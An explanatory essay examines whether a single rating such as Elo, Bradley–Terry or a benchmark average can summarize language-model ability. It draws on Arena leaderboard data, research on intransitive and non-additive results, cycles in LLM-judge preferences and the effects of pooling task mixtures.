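# Can a single rating summarize AI capability across different tasks?

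## What a rating is and what a summary must preserve

A rating is a number that represents a competitor's strength. The difference between two competitors' ratings is meant to predict which of them will win. Chess players have had ratings for decades, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have had them since 2023. Other single numbers for AI models are averages of a model's scores on several sets of test questions.

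A single rating reduces a model's performance at writing software, translating Portuguese and answering chemistry questions to one number. Because models have different strengths, that number can't preserve everything about what each does well. How much it preserves depends on how performance on the different tasks is related and on what the reader wants to learn.

### From comparisons to ratings

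A pairwise comparison is a contest between two competitors with a recorded result, such as a chess game or a reader's choice between two answers to the same question. It is useful when judges share no marking scheme. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this reason for using it in *Chatbot Arena*, which introduced the best-known leaderboard for language models. They could not expect tens of thousands of strangers to apply one rubric, so they asked each visitor only which answer was better.

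The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns a heap of such results into ratings. It gives each competitor one number. If A has the number a and B has the number b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The same statement is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of winning and the probability of losing. A's log-odds against B are a − b. Competitors with equal numbers each win half the time. The formula uses only differences, so adding 1,000 to everyone's number changes no prediction, and the zero point is a convention. A statistician fits the model by finding the numbers that make the observed wins and losses most probable, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

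Chess uses the same curve in different units. On the scale of Arpad Elo, who devised the chess system, 10 takes the place of e and 400 points make one unit:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Suppose A is rated 1,500 and B is rated 1,400. The exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A wins with probability 1/1.56, or about 64%. A gap of 50 points gives about 57%, and a gap of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. The choice of base is easy to get wrong. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with base 10 but reports a 0.53 chance of winning for a gap of 50 points, which is the result with base e. Base 10 gives 0.57.

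Elo's method also has a rule for changing ratings after each game:

new a = a + k × (S − P).

Here S is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost, P is the probability of A winning that was calculated from the ratings before the game, and k sets the size of the update. Elo used k values of 16 and 32. With k at 32, a player rated 1,500 gains about 11.5 points for beating a player rated 1,400 and drops about 20.5 for losing. Those gains and losses cancel if the higher-rated player wins 64% of the games, as the ratings predict, so the ratings stop drifting once the predictions match the results. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that each update is a small step towards lower prediction error, measured by the same logarithmic loss that a Bradley–Terry fit minimizes.

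The two methods therefore estimate the same quantity but treat time differently. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games and give recent ones more weight, which suits a teenager who is improving at chess. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the games at once, which better suits a released model that doesn't change. Arena's early leaderboards used Elo scores, and Chiang and colleagues explain that they switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates.

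### How Arena makes its leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that began collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both as bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes do not affect the rankings.

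Arena processes votes in several steps before publishing ratings, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records how those steps have changed. Arena limits how many copies of the most common prompts it keeps, a filter that removed about a tenth of submitted votes when the company described it in July 2025. It also drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, and votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes. Because some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that pair is compared.

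The regression can also include terms for factors other than the models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in length between the two answers, along with counts of headings, bold text and lists. Voters favoured long answers, and once the regression allowed for this, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of its time while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles partway through. These votes brought longer and harder prompts and more coding, but also two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

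Arena (2026) presents its main text leaderboard as an answer to which model is best at everyday chat. A model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. By 22 November 2026, the leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. On the Elo scale, a 7-point lead means that Carbon should win about 51% of comparisons between the two.

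Ranks make such gaps look larger than they are. In Arena's table with error margins from the same month, the leader has 1,526 points, give or take 10, and the model in fiftieth place has 1,471. The leader should beat it only about 58% of the time. Beside each rank, Arena prints a "rank spread", the range of places the model could hold given all the models' margins of error. The leader's spread is first to third, and the fiftieth-place model's is 29th to 61st.

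Arena also has separate leaderboards for eight occupational fields and for "expert" prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts when it introduced the category in November 2025. Its leaderboard for models that carry out longer jobs with tools uses both votes and behaviour such as retries and file downloads.

### Ratings, averages and the choice of weights

The older way to compare models is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right, and its overall score is the average over several benchmarks. This average doesn't depend on other models, but a rating does. As Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* puts it, a Bradley–Terry score reflects a model's match-ups "against other models in the pool", so a rating of 1,527 can't be interpreted without knowing the other models' ratings. Benchmark scores also stop at 100%, whereas ratings have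 no upper limit.

Fixed questions can leak into developers' training data, and many things people ask a chatbot have no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues built Arena partly for these reasons. But a vote records which answer someone liked, and the effect of length shows that correctness is not the only reason people like an answer.

A rating resembles a benchmark average, with opponents in place of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues show that when ratings reproduce every win rate exactly, a competitor's rating, measured relative to the pool's average, equals its log-odds of winning averaged over the pool. In both cases, someone has to decide what to include in the average and how much weight each item gets. A benchmark's designer makes these decisions, while on Arena the visitors largely make them through what they choose to ask.

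Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to settle the matter once for every possible machine. They did not want a measure like IQ, which places a person relative to a group, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the group changes whenever technology advances. They wanted an absolute scale. Their definition equates intelligence with success at reaching goals across a wide range of environments. The formal version takes every environment that a computer program could generate, works out the reward an agent can expect to collect in each, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

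intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−n) × expected reward,

where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment that needs ten more bits therefore counts about a thousandth as much. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Nobody can compute this number exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only "asymptotically computable" and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. The weights are a more serious problem. Balduzzi and colleagues object that they favor the simplest tasks heavily, perhaps too heavily. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by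 decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the reason for preferring these weights is gone, and different weights can change which agent scores higher. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that excels in simple environments and fails in intricate ones outscores an agent with the opposite strengths, but it can lose under more even weights. Legg and Hutter call weighting different areas a fundamental problem for both human intelligence tests and their own measure.

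### Four things a single number might preserve

People who ask whether one number can summarize a model's abilities may want to learn any of four things from it: the order of the models, the size of the gaps between them, a model's result on a particular task, or whether a model has crossed a level that matters for safety. The answer depends on which one they want, and the invented scores below, in percent, show how much it can vary.

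| Model | Coding | Translation | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 80 | 50 |

A number preserves the order of the models if, in each pair, the model with the higher number wins more often than it loses. The average preserves the order here because it ranks A above B and B above C, and each model beats every model below it on two of the three tasks. A rating fitted to those wins and losses would give the same order. Preserving the order is the least a summary should do, but no single number can do it if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

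To preserve the gaps, equal differences in score must represent equal amounts of something. On a Bradley–Terry scale, the difference between two ratings corresponds to the log-odds that one model beats the other. In the table, A's average lead of 10 points over B combines leads of 30 and 20 points on two tasks with a deficit of 20 on the third, so it doesn't match the gap on any of them. Gaps also change with scoring choices that barely affect the order. When Arena leaves tied votes out of its calculation, the distance between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, while the first eight models keep their places. Anyone who measures the speed of progress by the rise of a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index that the research group Epoch AI computes from about forty benchmarks, needs the gaps to be meaningful as well as the order.

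A buyer usually cares about the result on a particular task, and the average loses it. C comes last overall but first in chemistry. Nobody could work that out from the averages of 70, 60 and 50, which would be the same if each model scored equally on all three tasks.

Ratings from votes lose information in the same way. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models and two populations of users. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second has ten equal-sized groups with much more varied tastes. Every pair of models splits the vote 60 to 40 in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit returns the same ranking for both. But if people try only the top three models, everyone in the second population finds a personal favourite among them, while 40% of people in the first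 see only the three models they like least. The same thing can happen when groups use the models for different tasks.

A model either has or has not reached the safety-relevant level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. To show which, a rating must be accurate near that level. Predicting scores well in general is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose the worrying level in the table is 70% in chemistry, which only C has reached. A cut-off of 65 on the average would flag A, which has not reached that level, and miss C. A cut-off low enough to catch C would flag all three models. Real models may be easier to judge than these invented ones. If their skill in chemistry always rose together with their skill in coding and translation, a cut-off on the average would work well, but that needs to be checked against test results.

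## Transitivity and additivity: when one number reproduces every win rate

Results are transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. "Usually" means more than half the time, so transitivity depends only on which competitor is favoured in each pair. Additivity is stricter because it also depends on how strongly they are favoured. It requires A's log-odds of beating C to equal A's log-odds of beating B plus B's log-odds of beating C. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so if A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 70% of the time (odds of 2.33), A must beat C 78% of the time (odds of 3.5).

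Suppose A beats C only 60% of the time. The results are still transitive, and the order A, B, C gives the right favourite in every pair. But no three ratings can reproduce all three win rates. If A beats C only 45% of the time, the results form a cycle, and no order gives the right favourite in every pair. Additive results are always transitive, but the 60% example shows that the reverse is not always true.

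### When ratings are exact

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly if, and only if, every three competitors satisfy

log-odds(A against B) + log-odds(B against C) + log-odds(C against A) = 0.

If ratings exist, the sum is (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which is zero. To prove the converse, we can give A a rating of zero and all the others ratings equal to their log-odds against A. The condition on A, B and C then implies that B's log-odds against C equal b − c, and the same argument applies to every other pair.

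The 427 models on Arena's main leaderboard in November 2026 make 90,951 pairs. Since the zero point is a convention, only 426 numbers are free to account for all those win rates. Many of the pairs may never have met, so some triples can't be checked. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the condition for incomplete tables: the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of pairs that have met, however long the loop is.

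### Splitting a table of results into two parts

When the condition fails, a researcher can still separate what ratings explain from what they miss. Balduzzi and colleagues start with a table of log-odds for every pair and use each competitor's average over the field as its rating. The differences between these ratings form the transitive part of the table. Subtracting them from the table leaves the cyclic part, in which every competitor averages zero. The cyclic part therefore contains no information about who is better overall, only about who does better against whom than the ratings predict. The sums of squared entries in the two parts add up to the sum for the original table, so a researcher can calculate what share of that total is cyclic.

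Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic. In a softened version, each move wins 90% of the time against the move it normally beats, which is a log-odds of 2.2. Rock has 2.2 against scissors and −2.2 against paper, so it averages zero, as do paper and scissors. All three therefore get equal ratings, which predict 50% for every pair and are wrong each time. The log-odds around the loop sum to 6.6.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle in real results from eight Go programs. Seven were variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, and the eighth was Zen, a rival program. One AlphaGo variant used a value network, which estimates who is winning in a given position, and another used a policy network, which proposes moves. The table compares the actual results with the predictions of Elo and of multidimensional Elo, an extension described below.

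| Result | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. Averaged over its two opponents here, the policy network wins 65% of its games, the value network 55% and Zen 30%. Elo ratings rank the programs in that order, which is a reasonable summary of how each did overall but a poor guide to whether the value network will beat Zen.

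### Transitive results that are not additive

The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because a table can have one without containing a cycle. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, give an example with three players who may choose only rock or scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. Player 1 chooses rock 90% of the time, player 2 50% and player 3 10%. Whoever chooses rock more often is the favourite, so the results are transitive. Player 1 beats player 2 70% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 at the same rate. Additivity would require player 1 to beat player 3 84% of the time, but the actual rate is 90%. The cyclic part accounts for about 1.3% of the sum of the table's squared entries.

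One number per player, the share of rock, determines every win rate in this game. A player's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between the two shares, so it is linear in that difference, not logistic. A failure of additivity therefore doesn't prove that competitors need more than one number each, because the logistic curve may be the wrong one.

The failure can also reverse the players' order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 60% of the time against each opponent and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, player 1 wins 60% of its games overall and player 2 wins 67.5%. Fitted ratings always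 match each player's total number of wins, so player 2 gets the highest rating. The ratings give player 1 a 44% chance of beating player 2, but the true chance is 60%. With player 2 at 95% against player 3, this reversal happens whenever player 1's win rate is below 65%.

Xing constructs the same kind of reversal for human voters. If people easily notice that B is better than C but have to concentrate to see that A is better than B, B will beat C by a wide margin and A will beat B by a narrow one. A majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted ratings can still place B above A.

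Whether this is an error depends on what "better" means. Player 2 does win more often against the field, which is what a Bradley–Terry rating measures. If results are transitive and no pair is exactly tied, counting how many opponents each competitor usually beats gives an order that is right about every pair. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, prove that Elo ratings also give the correct order if the winning margins are small and not too unequal. For other transitive games, they compress the margins to be nearly equal, compute Elo ratings from the compressed table, and then undo the compression.

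To find out which kind of game people actually play, Bertrand and colleagues gave each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. Under this "disc rating",

log-odds(A against B) = v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B).

The more consistent a player is, the more reliably it beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If everyone's consistency is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If consistencies differ but are all positive, the stronger player is still the favourite in every pair, so the results are transitive but not additive. If no set of positive consistencies fits the results, the fitted game is cyclic.

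The researchers fitted disc ratings to more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy game that experts regard as partly cyclic. They kept only pairs of players who had met many times. Chess came out fully transitive when each pair had more than 80 games. StarCraft also looked largely transitive, but less clearly than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. The researchers also compared disc ratings with Elo on games played by computer programs, hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. Disc ratings generally predicted the hidden results better, which is evidence against additivity.

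### Why ratings depend on who meets whom

If results are additive, it doesn't matter much who plays whom, because every chain of opponents gives the same rating gap between two players. Hamilton and colleagues prove that it does matter as soon as additivity fails. They fix the win probabilities and the schedule, meaning the share of games each pair plays, and ask where Elo ratings end up. Every game moves the ratings, so they never settle completely, but they hover around a point where each player's expected gains and losses cancel. Each schedule has exactly one such point, provided that a chain of opponents connects every pair of players.

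The proof uses schedules with the fewest pairings that connect all the players. For n players, that is n − 1 pairings, which form no loops, so ratings can match every win rate in the schedule. The rating gap between any two players is then the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. If results are not additive, some pair of players has two possible paths with different sums. A schedule that contains the first path and a schedule that contains the second will then give the same players different ratings, even though their abilities are the same.

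For the rock-and-scissors players, the rating gap between players 1 and 3 depends on the schedule. A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 147 Elo points, and a 90% win rate to 382. If players 1 and 3 never meet, the gap between them is 147 + 147 = 294 points. If they do meet and player 2 plays only one of them, the gap is 382. The order of the players is the same under both schedules, but in a cycle the order can change too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A ranks first if C and A never meet, B if A and B never meet, and C if B and C never meet. Schedules in between give a continuous range of ratings.

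Arena's weighting of votes helps with this by treating all pairs that have met as if they had met equally often, but pairs that have never met are still missing. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), a complete and balanced design lets the ratings be interpreted as the part of the results that score differences can express, but the ratings still don't fit the rest.

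### Ratings with extra dimensions

Giving each competitor more numbers can capture the cyclic part of the win rates only if those numbers interact with the opponent's. If a model has separate scores for five skills and a fixed formula weights and adds them, the total is a single number again and can't produce a cycle.

In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, each competitor has a rating r and a point (x, y) on a plane:

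log-odds(A against B) = r_A − r_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B).

The term in brackets changes sign when A and B swap places, as it should. If three competitors' points form a triangle around the origin, each has an advantage over the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Further pairs of coordinates allow more complicated cycles. With one pair of coordinates, the model correctly predicts the favourite in all three of the Go program pairs above. But it uses 24 numbers, three for each of eight programs, to describe 28 pairs of programs, so a close fit is not very surprising.

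A better test is to predict results the model has not seen, and the evidence is mixed. In tests by Bertrand and colleagues, disc ratings, which use two numbers per player, predicted better than multidimensional Elo, which used three. But on randomly generated results, models with more numbers per player fitted the noise and predicted worse. More numbers also did not improve predictions for Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and the researchers could not explain why.

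*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tests rating systems as they are normally used, by predicting each game from earlier ones. The study finds that real games do not follow a Bradley–Terry model with fixed ratings. Elo and similar systems still predicted better than Elo2k, a version with extra dimensions, in chess, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Go and Renju. The amount of data per player probably explains part of the difference from Bertrand and colleagues' result, because a simple model that is slightly wrong can predict better than a flexible one that has too few games to learn from.

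Extra dimensions also make it harder to read an order from a rating, which is a rating's main attraction. Vadori and Savani show that the transitive component of a multidimensional Elo or disc rating can put competitors in the wrong order even when the actual results are transitive. In rare cases, the method behind disc ratings splits a transitive game into only cyclic components.

### Cycles that arise by chance

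Cycles on a leaderboard can arise by chance, which is a reason to check whether they are real before adding dimensions to the ratings. If three models are exactly equal in quality, each of the three pairs will still have a narrow winner by luck. Two of the eight equally likely combinations of winners are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look cyclic, and collecting more votes doesn't lower that fraction.

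Many leading models are close to equal. Arena's top model has a win rate of only about 51% against the runner-up, and measuring a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 decisive votes between the two models. If the votes on Arena's main leaderboard were spread evenly, each pair would have about 100, enough to measure a win rate to within about ten points. Most apparent cycles among the top models would therefore be due to chance.

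Xing tested for real departures from additivity in an early set of 57,477 Arena votes. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the table. To see how much of that could be due to chance, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the same number of votes for each pair 2,000 times. The model assumes additivity, so any cyclic share in the simulated votes came from chance. That share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

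Arena votes depart from additivity slightly more than chance would explain. Xing estimates that, after removing sampling noise, the best single set of ratings loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a vote between two equal models. The excess over chance was largest for coding prompts. Xing also warns that pooling votes on different prompts and from different people can create cycles even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. The test measures departures from additivity, so it doesn't show that any three models actually beat each other in a circle.

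### Which Arena votes break additivity

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the source of the misfit in a much larger set of about 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They started from an old idea in the theory of choice. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners comparing them judge those details and may largely agree on which is better. Choosing between either recording and a different piece is more a matter of taste. If the same is true of language models, votes between near-copies should be more lopsided than the models' ratings imply.

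The researchers used public names and documentation to sort the pairs by how closely the two models were related, and they did this before using any votes. They then fitted

log-odds(A against B) = k × (a − b),

with k set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated separately for each kind of relation. After they dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million votes remained. The last column of the table comes from a smaller set of votes on newer models, cast between April and July 2025.

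| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier k | 95% interval | k in 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. For example, results against shared opponents imply that Llama 3 70B would win 60.3% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of 7,797.

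Comparing direct results with those implied by shared opponents also provides a check that doesn't rely on the fitted multipliers. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were on average 0.99 times the implied ones, very close to the 1 that additivity requires. For the three kinds of relatives, in the order of the table, they were 1.28, 1.23 and 1.10 times the implied ones. The result for versions is sensitive to how ties are counted, and ties are more common between relatives. When the researchers counted each tie as half a win for both models, as Arena does, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. They stayed above 1 under every other check on the main data, including separate analyses of coding and non-coding prompts and one that gave every model a new rating each week.

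These multipliers break additivity without creating any cycles, because the higher-rated model remains the favourite in every pair. They also hardly affect the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the multipliers, ratings moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no model changed rank by more than three places.

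They also tested a model that allows cycles, with four extra numbers for each language model. On unseen votes, it and other flexible alternatives reduced prediction error by at most about 0.02% compared with plain Bradley–Terry, and they predicted worse on pairs of language models missing from the training data. This test should have detected strong, stable cycles if they were common among these language models, but it can't rule out small cycles or cycles on particular kinds of prompts.

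The cause of the multipliers is less clear. Similar wording predicted lopsided votes, and it accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data but not in the 2024 data. Bakshi and colleagues also point out that near-copies conflict with Xing's explanation. If limited attention were the main problem, pairs that are hard to tell apart should produce votes closer to 50–50 than their ratings imply, but near-copies produce votes further from 50–50.

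This doesn't matter much to most leaderboard readers, but it does to a lab checking whether its new version beats the old one, because ratings are least accurate for that comparison. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between two such versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. An estimate from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes it used.

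### Cycles in the judgments of language models

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better. Cycles are much easier to find in these judgments. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. They chose four sets of three models, with different gaps in quality, and measured the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was between 4.0% and 8.5%, and it was highest when all three models were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% for every set, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

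Much of this intransitivity comes from position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle from three identical answers if A appears before B, B before C, and C before A. Xu and colleagues therefore had the judge see every pair in both orders and averaged the results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, switching the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions, and intransitivity was more common on such instructions. Some cycles remained for GPT-4-Turbo even where the order made no difference, so position bias does not explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more intransitive preferences.

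Averaging over instructions removes almost all of this intransitivity. When Xu and colleagues combined the preferences of GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, over all instructions, with each pair of responses shown in both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. A few appeared when they used a single random order for each comparison. Additivity still failed slightly. The judge rated GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o as equal and preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so under additivity it should also have preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time.

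Small failures like this matter when every model is compared with only one other. A benchmark with a fixed baseline uses the same kind of minimal schedule as Hamilton and colleagues' proof. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%, after correcting for answer length in both cases.

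Better judges seem to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports less intransitivity from GPT-4o than from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These judges are old now, and current models would probably be more consistent.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In the comparisons for coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge, yet a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. A low rate of cyclic triples can affect this many documents, though Gupta and Kumar treat the second figure as a warning that the first one hides. Eight summaries make 56 triples, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being cyclic, 43% of documents would contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar also tried reversing the fewest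 judgments needed to remove every cycle. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking closer to that of human readers for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the other two.

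## Task mixtures: what pooling does to a rating

Most leaderboards combine votes on many kinds of task. The task mixture is the share of votes that comes from each kind, and a pooled rating is one fitted to all the votes as if they were of one kind. Xing warned that pooling can create cycles even if no individual's preferences are cyclic. Simple arithmetic explains how this happens and how a model can gain or lose rating points without changing.

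### A pooled win rate is a weighted average

If a fraction w₁ of the votes between A and B concern coding and a fraction w₂ concern writing, then across all those votes

P(A beats B) = w₁ × P(A beats B on coding) + w₂ × P(A beats B on writing).

Further kinds of task add further terms.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time on coding and 30% of the time on writing. If the votes are split equally between the two tasks, A wins 55% of them and leads by 35 points on the Elo scale. If coding makes up only 30% of the votes, A wins 45% and trails by 35 points. The models tie when coding's share is 40%. Changing the task shares alone therefore moves the gap by 70 points, which is more than the 55 points between first and fiftieth place on Arena in November 2026. Both pooled gaps are also much smaller than the gaps on the individual tasks, where A leads by 241 points on coding and trails by 147 on writing.

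Real task mixtures shift. In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported a rating of 1,201 for the March version of GPT-4 and 1,152 for the June version that had replaced it. The two versions had answered different people's prompts, so a change in prompts could have explained the gap. To test this, the researchers put the March version back on the platform. It was still doing well after about 1,000 new votes, which counts against that explanation. When Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May 2026, it told readers that some scores might shift slightly. The bias terms it added at the time don't correct for the resulting change in mixture.

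Pooling can break additivity even when no task reverses the order. Suppose A, B and C are equally good at translation, so each wins half its comparisons there. On coding, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. If each task supplies half the votes, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 74%, but additivity would require A to beat C 84% of the time. Each task fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the pooled results don't, because A can't beat C more than 100% of the time on coding, which limits its pooled win rate to 75%.

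### A cycle made from three consistent orders

Pooling three kinds of task can produce a cycle. Suppose coding, writing and maths each supply a third of the votes, and three models rank in a different order on each. On every task, each model beats the one ranked just below it 75% of the time, and the top model beats the bottom one 90% of the time. The odds are 3, 3 and 9, and since 3 × 3 = 9, each task is perfectly additive.

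| Task | Order | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A, B, C | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Writing | B, C, A | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Maths | C, A, B | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| All votes | none | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The pooled results are circular even though nobody's preferences are circular on any single task. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, explains that such cycles arise when the options differ in more than one respect and different respects decide different comparisons.

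If every pair has the same number of votes, each model wins half of its votes and all three get equal ratings. Those ratings make the models look interchangeable, although on each task the best model beats the worst nine times out of ten. If one pair has more votes than the other two, the ratings differ, but only because of the uneven vote counts. The winner of the most common pairing then gets the highest rating, as *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out for a similar cycle. Here, if A meets B twice as often as either meets C, A's rating is about 9 points above B's, with C halfway between.

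A cycle this weak is also hard to detect. Distinguishing a 53.3% win rate from 50% takes nearly 900 decisive votes per pair, about nine times the average for a pair on Arena's main leaderboard.

### Averaging log-odds instead

Averaging log-odds instead of win rates removes the cycle. A's log-odds against B are log 3 on coding, log 3 on maths and −log 9 on writing. Since log 9 is twice log 3, these sum to zero, so A and B tie. The other two pairs also tie.

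This works for any set of tasks that each fit the Bradley–Terry model. If A's ratings on two tasks are a₁ and a₂, and B's are b₁ and b₂, the average log-odds are

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂) − (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂).

The right-hand side is A's average rating minus B's average rating, so the averages are additive and can't form a cycle. Win rates lack this property because the logistic curve transforms each gap nonlinearly before averaging.

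The method needs a task label for every vote, enough votes to fit each task separately, and the same task shares for every pair. It also no longer predicts which model will win more votes. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time on coding but only 20% of the time on writing and on maths. The average log-odds correspond to a 65% win rate for A, but if the three tasks are equally common, A wins only 46% of the votes. Averaging log-odds gives extra influence to tasks where one model wins nearly every vote, and if A won every coding vote, the average would be infinite. A buyer who wants to know how often users will prefer A's answer should average the win rates. A buyer who cares about the size of A's advantage on each task may prefer the log-odds.

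### How much language and task divide Arena's votes

Moondra and colleagues argue that pooling seriously damages Arena's ratings. They fitted one pooled ranking to a public set of votes from 2025, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They then fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to the votes in each language, each language family, each of ten task categories, and each combination of a task with a language or family. Keeping every group with at least 50 votes gave 388 rankings. For comparison, they fitted rankings to random groups of votes and to votes grouped by hour.

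Splitting the votes by language made a much bigger difference than splitting them by task. The language rankings had wider gaps between models and gave higher probabilities to the winners of votes, while the task rankings did about as well as the pooled one. xAI's Grok 4 was third in the pooled ranking but 52nd for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise in the pooled data comes from groups with coherent but conflicting preferences, though their evidence for this varies widely in quality.

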